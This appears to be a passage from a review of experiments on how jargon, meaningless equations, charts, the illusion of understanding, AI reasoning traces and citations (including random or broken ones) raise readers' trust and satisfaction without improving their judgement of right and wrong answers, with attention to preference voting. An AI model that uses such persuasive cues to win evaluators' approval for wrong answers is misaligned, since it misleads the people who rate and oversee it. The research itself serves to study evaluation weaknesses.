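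The same idea may explain why later studies of irrelevant neuroscience, unlike the original one by Weisberg and colleagues, did not find a larger boost for bad explanations than for good ones. The good explanations in those studies gave a reason in about a sentence, which left room to add an underlying mechanism, whereas Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations already spelled the mechanism out. However, all of Cruz and Lombrozo's results are based on three to five topics, and ratings in the neuroscience experiments varied a lot from one item to the next.

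### When readers have to explain

If jargon works by hiding gaps in an explanation, making people look for those gaps should weaken its effect. Cruz and Lombrozo had 1,026 people read and rate explanations, answer a question about each, and rate it again. For an explanation about candles, for example, people had to say how dangerous chemicals change cell replication, which the complete version covered and the circular version did not. They had to spend at least 30 seconds on their answer. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.54 points after it. For complete explanations, the change in jargon's effect was small and not statistically significant. However, the question contained jargon whenever the explanation did, so part of the drop may have occurred because the question was harder.

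Another experiment used a method from research on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works until they try to explain it. In it, 512 people rated how satisfying they found four circular explanations, two of which contained jargon. They then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the original explanations again. Ratings fell by 0.42 points for explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for plain ones, which cut the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Writing also made people see more gaps in the explanations with jargon, but not in the plain ones.

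Everybody in this experiment wrote explanations, so the effect of the delay alone is unknown. People rated the originals from memory the second time, and forgetting which ones had contained jargon would also have brought the ratings closer together. The experiment with follow-up questions is less open to this objection because people gave their new ratings straight after answering. About half of the effect remained in both experiments, so explaining is only a partial remedy.

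Jargon also made readers more confident in their own ability to explain. Before writing their own explanations, they expected other people to rate them about 0.8 points higher if they had read a version with jargon. After writing, the difference was about 0.2. Among the 374 people whose explanations were all usable, Cruz and Lombrozo found that only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any, so people usually didn't use the words that had made them more confident.

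A new group of 421 people rated the explanations that participants had written. Among explanations based on jargon versions, those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those based on plain versions, while those that dropped it scored about the same as the plain ones. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the people who remembered the terms may simply have been better writers. Still, jargon may keep its appeal when one layperson passes it on to another. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected readers of jargon to overrate their own explanations, but participants underrated them whichever version they had read.

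### A meaningless equation

Formulas are even harder for an outsider to check than technical terms. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk who reported a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white Americans. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

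Abstracts scored 4.7 points higher on average with the equation. The standard deviation was 21, so this is a small effect, of about the same size as the average for irrelevant neuroscience. It varied with the reader's field:

| Field of degree | People | Change with equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
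| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two increases were statistically significant. Eriksson groups medicine with the fields where the effect was absent, but 16 people are too few to tell whether it belongs there. He also recorded people's degrees but not their mathematical training, so something other than that training could have protected the scientists and engineers. General research experience did not protect people, since those who had read more than a hundred research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between ten and a hundred. Expertise gave similarly narrow protection against irrelevant neuroscience, which is some reason to worry that educated evaluators won't see through a formula.

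### The dispute over graphs and chemical formulas

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University claimed in *Blinded with science* (2014) that even trivial signs of science are persuasive. Tal describes the experiments in The Jury Expert's *Looks like science must be true* (2015). In one, 61 people read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%, and half of them saw a bar chart of those two numbers. People who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 out of 9, compared with 6.12 for the others, and 97% of them said it would reduce illness, compared with 68%. In an experiment with 56 students, scores were also higher with the chart, at 5.75 against 4.66. In a third, with 57 visitors to a shopping mall, those who saw an anti-inflammatory drug's chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, while the rest expected about four.

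Tal argued that the chart told readers nothing new and persuaded them because they associate graphs with science. As evidence, he reported that it had more influence on students who said they believed in science. But a chart can also help people understand numbers they have already read. Tal and Wansink had checked for this by asking students, about half an hour later, to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness, but a person can remember a number without understanding it.

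Dragicevic and Jansen replicated the chart experiments four times in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts* and tested understanding directly. After rating the drug, participants imagined 20 patients who would catch a cold without it and estimated how many would still catch one if they took it. With the original numbers, the best answer was 11. None of the four experiments, which had 623 participants in all, found that the chart increased belief in the drug. In the first, 90% of people without the chart and 87% of those with it thought that the drug reduced illness. In the last, which used Americans on Mechanical Turk as Tal's first experiment had, the chart reduced belief in the drug. From the pooled results, Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart probably helped understanding slightly and probably reduced persuasion.

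Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain the disagreement. Most of it came from people who saw no chart. These people rated the drug 4.7 out of 9 in the student experiment, but about 6.5 in the replication, after reading the same text. The original samples were small, so the unusually low ratings without a chart may have been due to chance. Dragicevic and Jansen did not retest the chemical formula, and the original result for it, from 57 people with a *p*-value of .05, is too weak to rely on by itself.

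The laboratory's record is another reason for caution. A Cornell faculty committee concluded that Wansink had misreported data and used "problematic statistical techniques", according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Prof Brian Wansink Resigns After Academic Misconduct Investigation* (2018). Wansink told the Associated Press (2018) that he had made mistakes but never committed fraud. He had 13 retractions by September 2018, according to Yeager's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*. Tal was the first author of two of the six papers the JAMA journals retracted, and Retraction Watch's *Caught Our Notice* (2018) includes both in its list of suspect articles.

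None of this is direct evidence against the chart paper, which the journal had not retracted by March 2018. The four failed replications are the better reason to doubt its finding. In *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some* (Discover, 2018), Tal said that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and found the same results. A reanalysis can catch statistical errors, but it cannot show that the effect would appear in new people.

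### Long words and processing fluency

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer found that needlessly complex wording made readers judge writers less favorably. When he replaced ordinary words in graduate application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus, readers were less willing to admit the applicants. He also compared a simpler and a more complex translation of a passage by Descartes, and a dissertation abstract with a simplified version. Both times, readers thought the author of the simpler text was more intelligent, whether or not they had expected the text to be good.

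The usual explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes something in. Readers notice that a text is hard to read and blame the author. In support of this, Oppenheimer found that printing the same words in a hard-to-read font also made the author seem less intelligent. When the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers stopped blaming the author and even overcorrected in the author's favour. Tal acknowledged the same principle in The Jury Expert, suggesting that a simple graph might persuade a jury better than brain scans or heavy jargon.

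Technical terms can put readers off too. In an Ohio State University study described by We Rep STEM, 650 adults read three paragraphs on scientific topics. Half read plain versions and half read versions with jargon. The jargon made readers feel that the text was not meant for them, and supplying definitions did not help. Shulman, the lead researcher, and her group had also found that the same participants were less persuaded by the science when they read jargon, apparently because people who struggle with a text start to argue against it.

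### Whether one account fits both directions

The fluency and gap-filling accounts can both be true. Jargon could always lower readers' opinion of a text by making it harder to read, but sometimes also raise it by seeming to supply a missing mechanism. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, the second effect was larger only for circular explanations. Oppenheimer's long synonyms had only the first effect, since a longer word for "use" does not look like a mechanism. The Ohio State paragraphs presumably had few explanatory gaps for jargon to fill.

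Eriksson's equation fits less well, because he added it to abstracts that already made sense. But abstracts leave out most of the method, so readers may have assumed that there was a rigorous analysis behind them. He did not ask readers whether they assumed this, and the equation may have impressed them simply because they associate mathematics with serious research.

Readers' expectations of the writer matter in some settings. In the mock trial by Cooper and colleagues, the jargon made the testimony harder to follow rather than filling a gap in it, and jurors seem to have relied on the witness's credentials for what they couldn't follow. Cruz and Lombrozo likewise expect their effect to depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, which a more sceptical audience might not do. But a good reputation does not excuse every kind of difficulty, since readers still judged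 Descartes less favourably in the complex translation.

The experiments conflict partly because they asked different questions. Ratings of comprehensibility fell in nearly every comparison, while ratings of satisfaction went up or down depending on the explanation. But the difference in questions does not fully explain why difficult words lowered ratings of the author's intelligence in Oppenheimer's experiments, while jargon raised the apparent expertise of the writers in Cruz and Lombrozo's. People may well think that someone who writes "acidogenesis" knows chemistry and that someone who writes "utilize" is showing off. The obvious test would be to put technical terms and pompous synonyms into the same explanation, but none of these experiments did.

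Preference votes are probably closer to ratings of satisfaction than of comprehensibility. But voters compare two answers, and Cruz and Lombrozo never showed anyone both a plain and a technical explanation of the same thing. Seeing both could help voters notice jargon that adds nothing, or it could make the plain answer seem incomplete.

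## Experiments on overestimating one's own understanding

In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, reading jargon made people more confident that they could explain a topic themselves. But people also overestimate how well they can explain things when they have been given nothing to read. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002) and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. An evaluator who has the illusion may think she can judge an answer when she can't. Psychologists have studied the illusion thoroughly, but they have much less evidence about whether it affects evaluators in this way.

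### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 on such a scale as a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as little more than a vague image. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

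Suppose someone who has used zippers all her life rates her understanding of them a 5. Asked to write out the steps, she says that pulling the tab up makes the teeth lock together. This is true but describes only what a zipper does. A fuller explanation is that the slider has two channels that merge into one, which brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle. Each tooth has a bump on one face and a hollow on the other, and the angle lets each bump slip into the hollow of a tooth from the opposite row. Once the rows are straight again, the teeth hold each other in place. When the slider moves down, a wedge inside it forces the rows apart. A suitable test question would be why a zipper comes open behind a worn slider. (The slider is too loose to press the teeth together.) If she can't get beyond her first sentence, she may well lower her rating to a 3.

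Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before, and later studies have replicated the result. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found this illusion of understanding for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Other researchers have found it in children, and in experts as well as novices.

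The drop is not necessarily large. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate six devices, explain one and rate them again. Their test statistic for the explained device, *t* = −4.62, can be converted into an effect size:

$$d = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{4.62}{\sqrt{240}} \approx 0.30$$

Here $d$ is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. A $d$ of 0.30 is easy to detect in a group of 240, but many individuals probably kept their rating or raised it. This experiment left out the training in how to use the scale, so the original procedure might give a different figure.

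### Why mechanisms are special

Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own understanding dropped more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. If the drop came from general overconfidence, or from a wish to look modest the second time, all the ratings should have fallen.

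Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion to features of explanatory understanding that other kinds of knowledge lack. People can immediately check whether they know the capital of Peru, because a name either comes to mind or doesn't. It is harder to tell when an explanation is complete, because each step can be explained further. People also rarely have to explain how a zipper works, so they seldom discover what they don't know. When a zipper is in front of them, they can see many of its parts and may mistake seeing them for understanding how the zipper works.

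Another reason is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. The same confusion could affect someone judging a technical answer. A patient who knows that a drug lowers blood pressure may feel that she understands it well enough to assess a claim about how it acts on the kidneys.

The difference between mechanisms and other knowledge is less clear-cut than the 2002 results implied. Meyers's thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found an illusion for film plots too, but again none for common procedures. People may find it easy to judge how well they know a procedure such as cooking pasta because they have done it and remember how it went.

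Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also object that people may misread the first rating question. "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?" *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who wants instructions and has no interest in short-range radio waves. If a participant rates her ability to use a zipper, and learns only from the writing task that the question was about its mechanism, her rating will fall even if she never overestimated her understanding.

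Misreading the scale probably accounts for part of the drop but is unlikely to account for all of it, because Rozenblit and Keil explained the scale before anyone used it. When they warned people that they would be tested, the drop was smaller but did not disappear, according to the blog Skeptophilia.

### Doubts that spread to other subjects

A more basic problem is that people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a subjective question than the second, even if nothing happens in between. The standard procedure has no group that rates twice without explaining anything. Ratings of facts and procedures are a partial check, but a control group is better.

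Meyers and colleagues added a control group in the second and third of their preregistered experiments, which had 327 and 264 participants. This group got a passage describing a bedroom instead of a request for an explanation. The researchers also told all participants that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next, from start to finish.

Participants in all three experiments rated every item again, including those they had not explained. Trying to explain one thing made them report knowing less about the others. After attempting to explain a zipper, for example, they thought they knew less about how snow forms. In the two experiments with control groups, the groups ended up unequal in size, which suggests that more people dropped out of one condition than the other. Those who quit may have been the least inclined to reflect on their knowledge. Meyers and colleagues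 reply that the effect was smaller in the third experiment, where this problem was worse. This is somewhat reassuring, though the two experiments could have differed for other reasons.

Psychologists usually say that explaining works by showing people the particular gaps in their knowledge. Some evidence supports this, since people who feel that their explanation of a device lacks major parts lower their ratings of their understanding more. But a gap in someone's knowledge of zippers is no evidence of a gap in their knowledge of snow, so trying to explain must also produce a more general doubt. That doubt might stop an evaluator from trusting her first impression of two answers about snow, but it would not help her identify which answer was wrong.

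### What people do after the illusion breaks

Fernbach and colleagues applied the method to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). After explaining in detail how policies would work, people reported understanding the policies less well and took less extreme positions on them. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have these effects. If this result were reliable, it would show that a false sense of understanding supports people's opinions and removing it makes them more cautious.

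Only the fall in self-rated understanding has proved reliable. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reproduced it with a much larger sample, but notes that the move toward moderate positions "has failed to consistently replicate". Crawford and Ruscio (2021) also found that people reported less understanding after explaining policies but held equally extreme positions. People can evidently learn that they do not understand a policy and still support it just as strongly. They may have supported it for other reasons, such as their values or party loyalty, which a failed explanation does not affect.

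The team from the larger replication also tested whether trying to explain a policy makes people more open to a persuasive argument. They expected it would, but as their title indicates, it can have the opposite effect.

Doubting their own understanding sometimes makes people defer to experts. In a 2020 study, Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain how an economic issue worked, such as the effect of trade with China on the American economy, and then told them what either professional economists or members of the public thought. After failing to explain the issue, people moved further toward the economists' view than toward the public's. This happened even when they had failed to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. Such deference is sensible when the experts are real, but someone judging anonymous answers must judge expertise from the text alone, so greater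 humility could make her rely more on authority cues. These experiments did not test whether participants could distinguish real expertise from imitation.

### Feeling informed, being satisfied and believing

Feeling that one understands a topic, finding an explanation satisfying and believing an answer is correct are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the others. A patient can believe her pharmacist's advice without feeling that she understands the drug. A historian of science can understand a theory of planetary motion and know that it is false. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that the sense of understanding often does not match actual understanding, and that this may affect scientists as well as laypeople.

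In the experiments on jargon and neuroscience, people could find an explanation more satisfying without being much readier to accept it. Some evidence suggests that a false feeling of understanding contributes to that satisfaction, since jargon lost about half of its extra appeal when people had to write their own explanations. That this feeling also leads people to believe wrong answers is an inference. To test it directly, researchers would have to weaken people's sense of understanding and see whether they then accepted fewer wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. The studies of policies come closest to this test, and most people's opinions in them did not change reliably.

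### Search engines and chatbots

Looking something up can also make people feel more knowledgeable than they are. Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on this in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). People who had searched the internet for explanations afterwards rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than people who had not searched. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content read. They concluded that people mistake information they can easily find online for knowledge in their own heads. Meyers and colleagues found almost the reverse effect, in which failing to explain one subject made people less confident about others.

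*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, extends this idea to AI and adds that trust in authority could worsen the illusion if people assume that a source has given them a deep explanation when it has given a shallow one. Authority cues could plausibly affect evaluators in this way, but the essay presents this only as a possibility.

An explanation can create an illusion of understanding even when people haven't searched for it. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners who watch an explainer video tend to assume that because they followed what happens, they also understand the underlying mechanism. A chatbot combines both conditions, since the user asks for information and then receives a fluent explanation.

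The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested whether getting a text from a chatbot affects people differently from reading the same text without one. In the study, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote their explanations, and then rated them. One group first asked a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third had no materials. The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. That group also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that only read the texts.

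Both groups received identical text, so the content cannot explain the difference. The students who asked for the answers may have read them less carefully, perhaps because they expected they could ask again. With about 34 students per group, the result needs replication. The students also never had to decide whether an answer was true, so the experiment is evidence about feeling informed and about learning, but not about accepting wrong answers.

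### Longer answers and visible reasoning

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people read a language model's answers with explanations and judge how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's judgments matched its accuracy more closely. Length worked much like an authority cue here. People may have taken it as a sign of thoroughness without feeling that they understood the topic any better.

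People who use AI also misjudge their own performance. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues. In one, 246 Americans used ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They estimated that they had answered about 17 correctly but averaged about 13. They scored roughly three points higher than an earlier group without AI, but lower than ChatGPT alone. In the other experiment, with 452 people, a bonus for accurate self-assessment did not correct the overestimation. The researchers suggest that fluent explanations may have created an illusion of explanatory depth, but they did not test this. Participants who let ChatGPT solve a problem may instead have overrated ChatGPT.

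*Explaining Too Much?* (2026), a later experiment by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, varied what users could see of a model's reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before answering, and some chatbots show users the trace or a summary of it. The researchers gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems and an AI assistant. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning beside each answer, and another saw a full trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the models were right on five of the ten, so people who always copied the assistant would score 50%.

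Seeing reasoning did not improve people's scores, and summaries did not help them assess themselves, though the researchers had predicted both. People who saw summaries trusted the assistant more and found it more pleasant to use, but did no better than people who saw only answers. People who saw full traces did worse and overestimated their scores the most. However, the full traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 provided only summaries. The traces' length, their style or the extra button could each have contributed to the difference. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, since GPT-5 produced both.

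Everyone in the experiment substantially overestimated their score, including people who saw no reasoning, so explanations cannot be the only cause. In a statistical analysis, how pleasant people found the assistant helped to account for their overestimation, but how much they trusted it did not. Fernandes and colleagues think that people mistake an easy, enjoyable interaction for good performance. However, this finding is a correlation, and people who thought they were doing well may have enjoyed themselves more as a result.

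Language models given an explanation can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two models stand in for non-expert readers and judge forecasts of household electricity use. In one task, the models estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had data about how the forecast was made and how accurate the forecasting system usually was, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a written explanation. Their average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 with only the forecast and its raw inputs, 3.81 with the data, and 3.92 with the explanation added, so most of the rise came from the data. The explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or confidence. In another of the experiments, placebo text with no useful content also raised confidence. People might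 respond differently from these models.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) come closest to the situation of an evaluator who cannot check an answer. They asked people whether they accepted an AI's answers, which the people had no way to verify. Different groups saw different kinds of explanation, including reasoning traces, summaries of traces, and explanations that the model wrote after answering. Reasoning traces and the explanations written afterwards, which the researchers call "persuasive but not informative", made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

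Whether such an explanation does harm depends on how often the AI is right. Let $p$ be the proportion of its answers that are correct, $h$ the proportion of correct answers that people accept, and $f$ the proportion of wrong answers that they accept. People decide correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so

$$P(\text{correct decision}) = p\,h + (1-p)(1-f)$$

As an invented example, suppose people accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when they see no explanation, and explanations raise both figures by 15 percentage points.

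| AI answers that are correct | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 51% |

When the AI is usually right, people make better decisions with explanations only because they accept more of its answers. A company could report this as evidence that its explanations help users, even though users would accept 55% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. When the AI is usually wrong, the same explanations make decisions worse. In all three rows, people accept correct answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, with or without explanations, so the explanations don't help them tell the two apart.

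Training on people's judgments depends on that ability. In a preference vote, a persuasive explanation may make the wrong answer win if only that answer has one, but the effects may cancel out if both answers do.

The experiment shows that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers, but not that people accepted them because they felt they understood the topic. They may have treated the explanation as a sign of competence, as jurors did with an expert's credentials, or assumed that a model that could give reasons had probably checked them.

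Palod and colleagues also tested a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against the AI's answer. This was the only kind that improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. An ordinary explanation supports the answer whether or not it is true, so readers who lack the knowledge to find objections don't see any. Voters in a preference comparison also see two answers, but each normally contains only arguments in its own favor, so voters still have to find the objections themselves.

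## Experiments with real, random and invented citations

A citation can make an answer look well supported, but a reader who opens the source may find that the answer is wrong or the citation is bad. A *fabricated citation* points to a source that does not exist, such as the invented cases some lawyers have cited in court filings. An *unsupported citation* points to a real source that does not back the claim beside it.

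### Citations on answers to people's own questions

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions about anything they liked. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut any that ran past three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group, and rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

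The researchers' software, not GPT-4, supplied the citations. It searched Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and attached the top result or the top five. These were the "valid" citations, although nobody verified that the pages supported the answer. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 instead got random ones, web addresses the software had found for other participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as bare numerals after the text, and readers had to hover over a numeral to see the address.

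Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Having citations, whether one or five, raised trust by about 0.17 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for irrelevant neuroscience, a random rating of a cited answer would be higher than a random rating of an uncited one about 55% of the time, compared with 57% for neuroscience. Ding and colleagues suggest that one citation may be enough to reassure people. Trust was also high even without citations, which left little room for four more to raise it.

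Because people chose their own questions, the experiment did not measure how many answers were wrong. If most were right, the extra trust may have done little harm.

### Whether random citations beat none

Ding and colleagues report that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". This is the most striking claim in the paper, but they never directly compare all the answers with random citations to all the answers without any. Their main regression, leaving out the demographic controls, is

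$$\text{trust} = a + 0.394\,C - 0.268\,R$$

where $C$ is 1 for an answer with citations and $R$ is 1 for random citations. If $R$ is 0 for every answer without citations, valid citations raise trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.394 − 0.268, or about 0.13. The paper gives no significance test for that last figure.

The figure also fits poorly with the raw averages. About 44% of the people who saw citations saw random ones, so the regression implies that cited answers average 0.28 points more than uncited ones, but the actual difference was 0.41. The demographic controls might explain this, or the researchers might have labelled some people in the group without citations as "random" too, since they describe the design as three numbers of citations crossed with two kinds. If the 0.27-point gap between valid and random citations is correct, the raw averages imply that answers with random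 citations average about 0.26 points more than uncited ones.

The researchers made one explicit comparison, between uncited answers and answers whose random citations people had checked:

| Way of comparing | Random citations minus none |
|---|---|
| Main regression, read at face value | +0.13 |
| Raw averages with the regression's gap between valid and random | about +0.26 |
| Only random citations that people checked | −0.18 (*p* = 0.38) |

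The last row is also inconclusive. People who check a citation may already doubt the answer, so their ratings could be low for reasons unrelated to what they found.

A further problem affects all the estimates. Each person gave about ten ratings, and some people are simply more trusting than others, but the published analysis code treats all 3,040 ratings as independent. For $m$ ratings per person with correlation $\rho$, the standard errors of comparisons between groups of people should be larger by a factor of

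$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The paper does not report the correlation. If it were 0.3, the standard errors would nearly double. The benefit of having citations would then be only just statistically significant, and the penalty for random ones would no longer be significant. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that citations raise trust, but weaker evidence about whether random citations raise it or how they compare with valid ones.

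### Links in AI search results

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Li and Aral collected nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows for some searches, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. People rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend. The trust score is the average of the first five ratings, with bias reversed.

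The researchers also tested whether bad links mattered in the group that saw links. For each person, they chose three of the seven answers at random and replaced one good link in each with a bad one. For five of the seven questions the bad link was broken, and for the other two it worked but led to an irrelevant page. The table gives the effects, with standard errors in brackets, and includes a separate group that saw coloured highlighting showing where Google had more or less confidence in the text.

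| Change to the AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding links | +0.091 (0.020) | +0.121 (0.029) |
| Replacing one good link with a bad one | −0.021 (0.014) | −0.008 (0.026) |
| Broken links only | −0.021 (0.017) | −0.024 (0.029) |
| Irrelevant links only | −0.009 (0.066) | +0.042 (0.089) |
| Highlighting certain and uncertain text | −0.157 (0.020) | −0.179 (0.029) |

Adding links raised both trust and sharing slightly. An increase of 0.091 is about 0.07 standard deviations, so a random rating with links would be higher than one without them only about 52% of the time. The standard errors for this comparison treat each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance alone would produce such differences, they got *p*-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, which are significant but not overwhelming.

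Bad links made no detectable difference. For broken links, the data are hard to reconcile with a loss of much more than 0.05 points. For irrelevant links, the estimate is so imprecise that they could have cancelled the whole benefit of having links. According to the abstract, links increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". This goes somewhat further than the test, because each altered answer had only one bad link and nobody saw an answer whose references were all fabricated.

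Two more cases came from Google's own mistakes. The answer about government policy to fight inflation recommended more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer about vaccines recommended a booster for a much narrower range of ages than its source did. Li and Aral left both out of the comparison of good and bad links because there was no correct version of either. But inflation was one of only three topics on which adding links significantly raised trust and willingness to share, along with AI's effect on jobs and civilian oversight of the police. Links therefore made people trust the wrong answer about inflation more, although an attentive reader would have noticed a problem from the title of one of its sources.

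Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. The paper's discussion also includes people with less AI experience in this list, but its results show no significant difference by how often people used AI. Links had no significant effect for six of the nine topics, including gun control, immigration and vaccines. People may already have firm opinions on these topics, but the average effect is also small enough that some topics would miss significance by chance.

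### Why the experiments disagree about validity

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted random citations less than valid ones, while Li and Aral found that people trusted bad links as much as good ones. In Ding's experiment, every citation on an answer was random, so the web address of any one of them could reveal the problem. In Li and Aral's, readers had to spot one bad link among good ones, and could usually tell it was broken only by clicking on it. It would make sense for people to notice the random citations more often.

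However, too few people checked the citations for this to explain the difference. They could only tell whether a citation was valid by hovering over its numeral, which they did on only about one answer in ten. Answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55 for trust, roughly 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Across all the answers, that lowers average trust by about 0.06 points, much less than the reported 0.27. Ding and colleagues also tested whether a bad citation made people trust the chatbot's later answers less, and found no significant change in trust after a check.

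The gap between valid and random citations is therefore probably due largely to chance. It comes from comparing 110 people with 87 others, all of whom asked different questions. Li and Aral compared each person's ratings of answers with good links to the same person's ratings of answers with a bad one, so differences between people could not distort the result. Their finding is more reliable, at least for a single broken link. It is also easier to explain, since readers who do not open links cannot react to what is behind them.

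### How often readers open citations

Ding and colleagues recorded a check on 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. This measure is generous because hovering over a citation counted as a check, even though it reveals only a web address and can happen by accident. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Five citations give people more to be curious about, but also more chances to hover over one by accident.

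People who checked citations also tended to report less trust. The researchers interpret this using philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic alone with the car. On that view, doubt makes people check. But finding a poor source could also create doubt, and the correlation doesn't show which happened.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The instructions did not mention references. Rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25% on every system. On ChatGPT, which students engaged with most, they were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with less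 accurate references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but these students rarely opened a source even though their task was to judge accuracy.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. Its 308 participants were told that they could click on the sources but not search the web themselves, and they opened at least one source on 25.8% of the answers that had any. Of these participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 did so on all four answers that had them. In a preliminary study, where 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, the rate was 63.8%, probably in part because a researcher was listening.

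Li and Aral counted all clicks on a page, including clicks to enter ratings, so their data do not show how often people clicked the links. Adding links led to about one extra click for every three answers and six more seconds per answer. Most of the extra attention went to the first few answers. Even when the bad link was in the first answer, where people were paying the most attention, they did not trust that answer or later ones significantly less.

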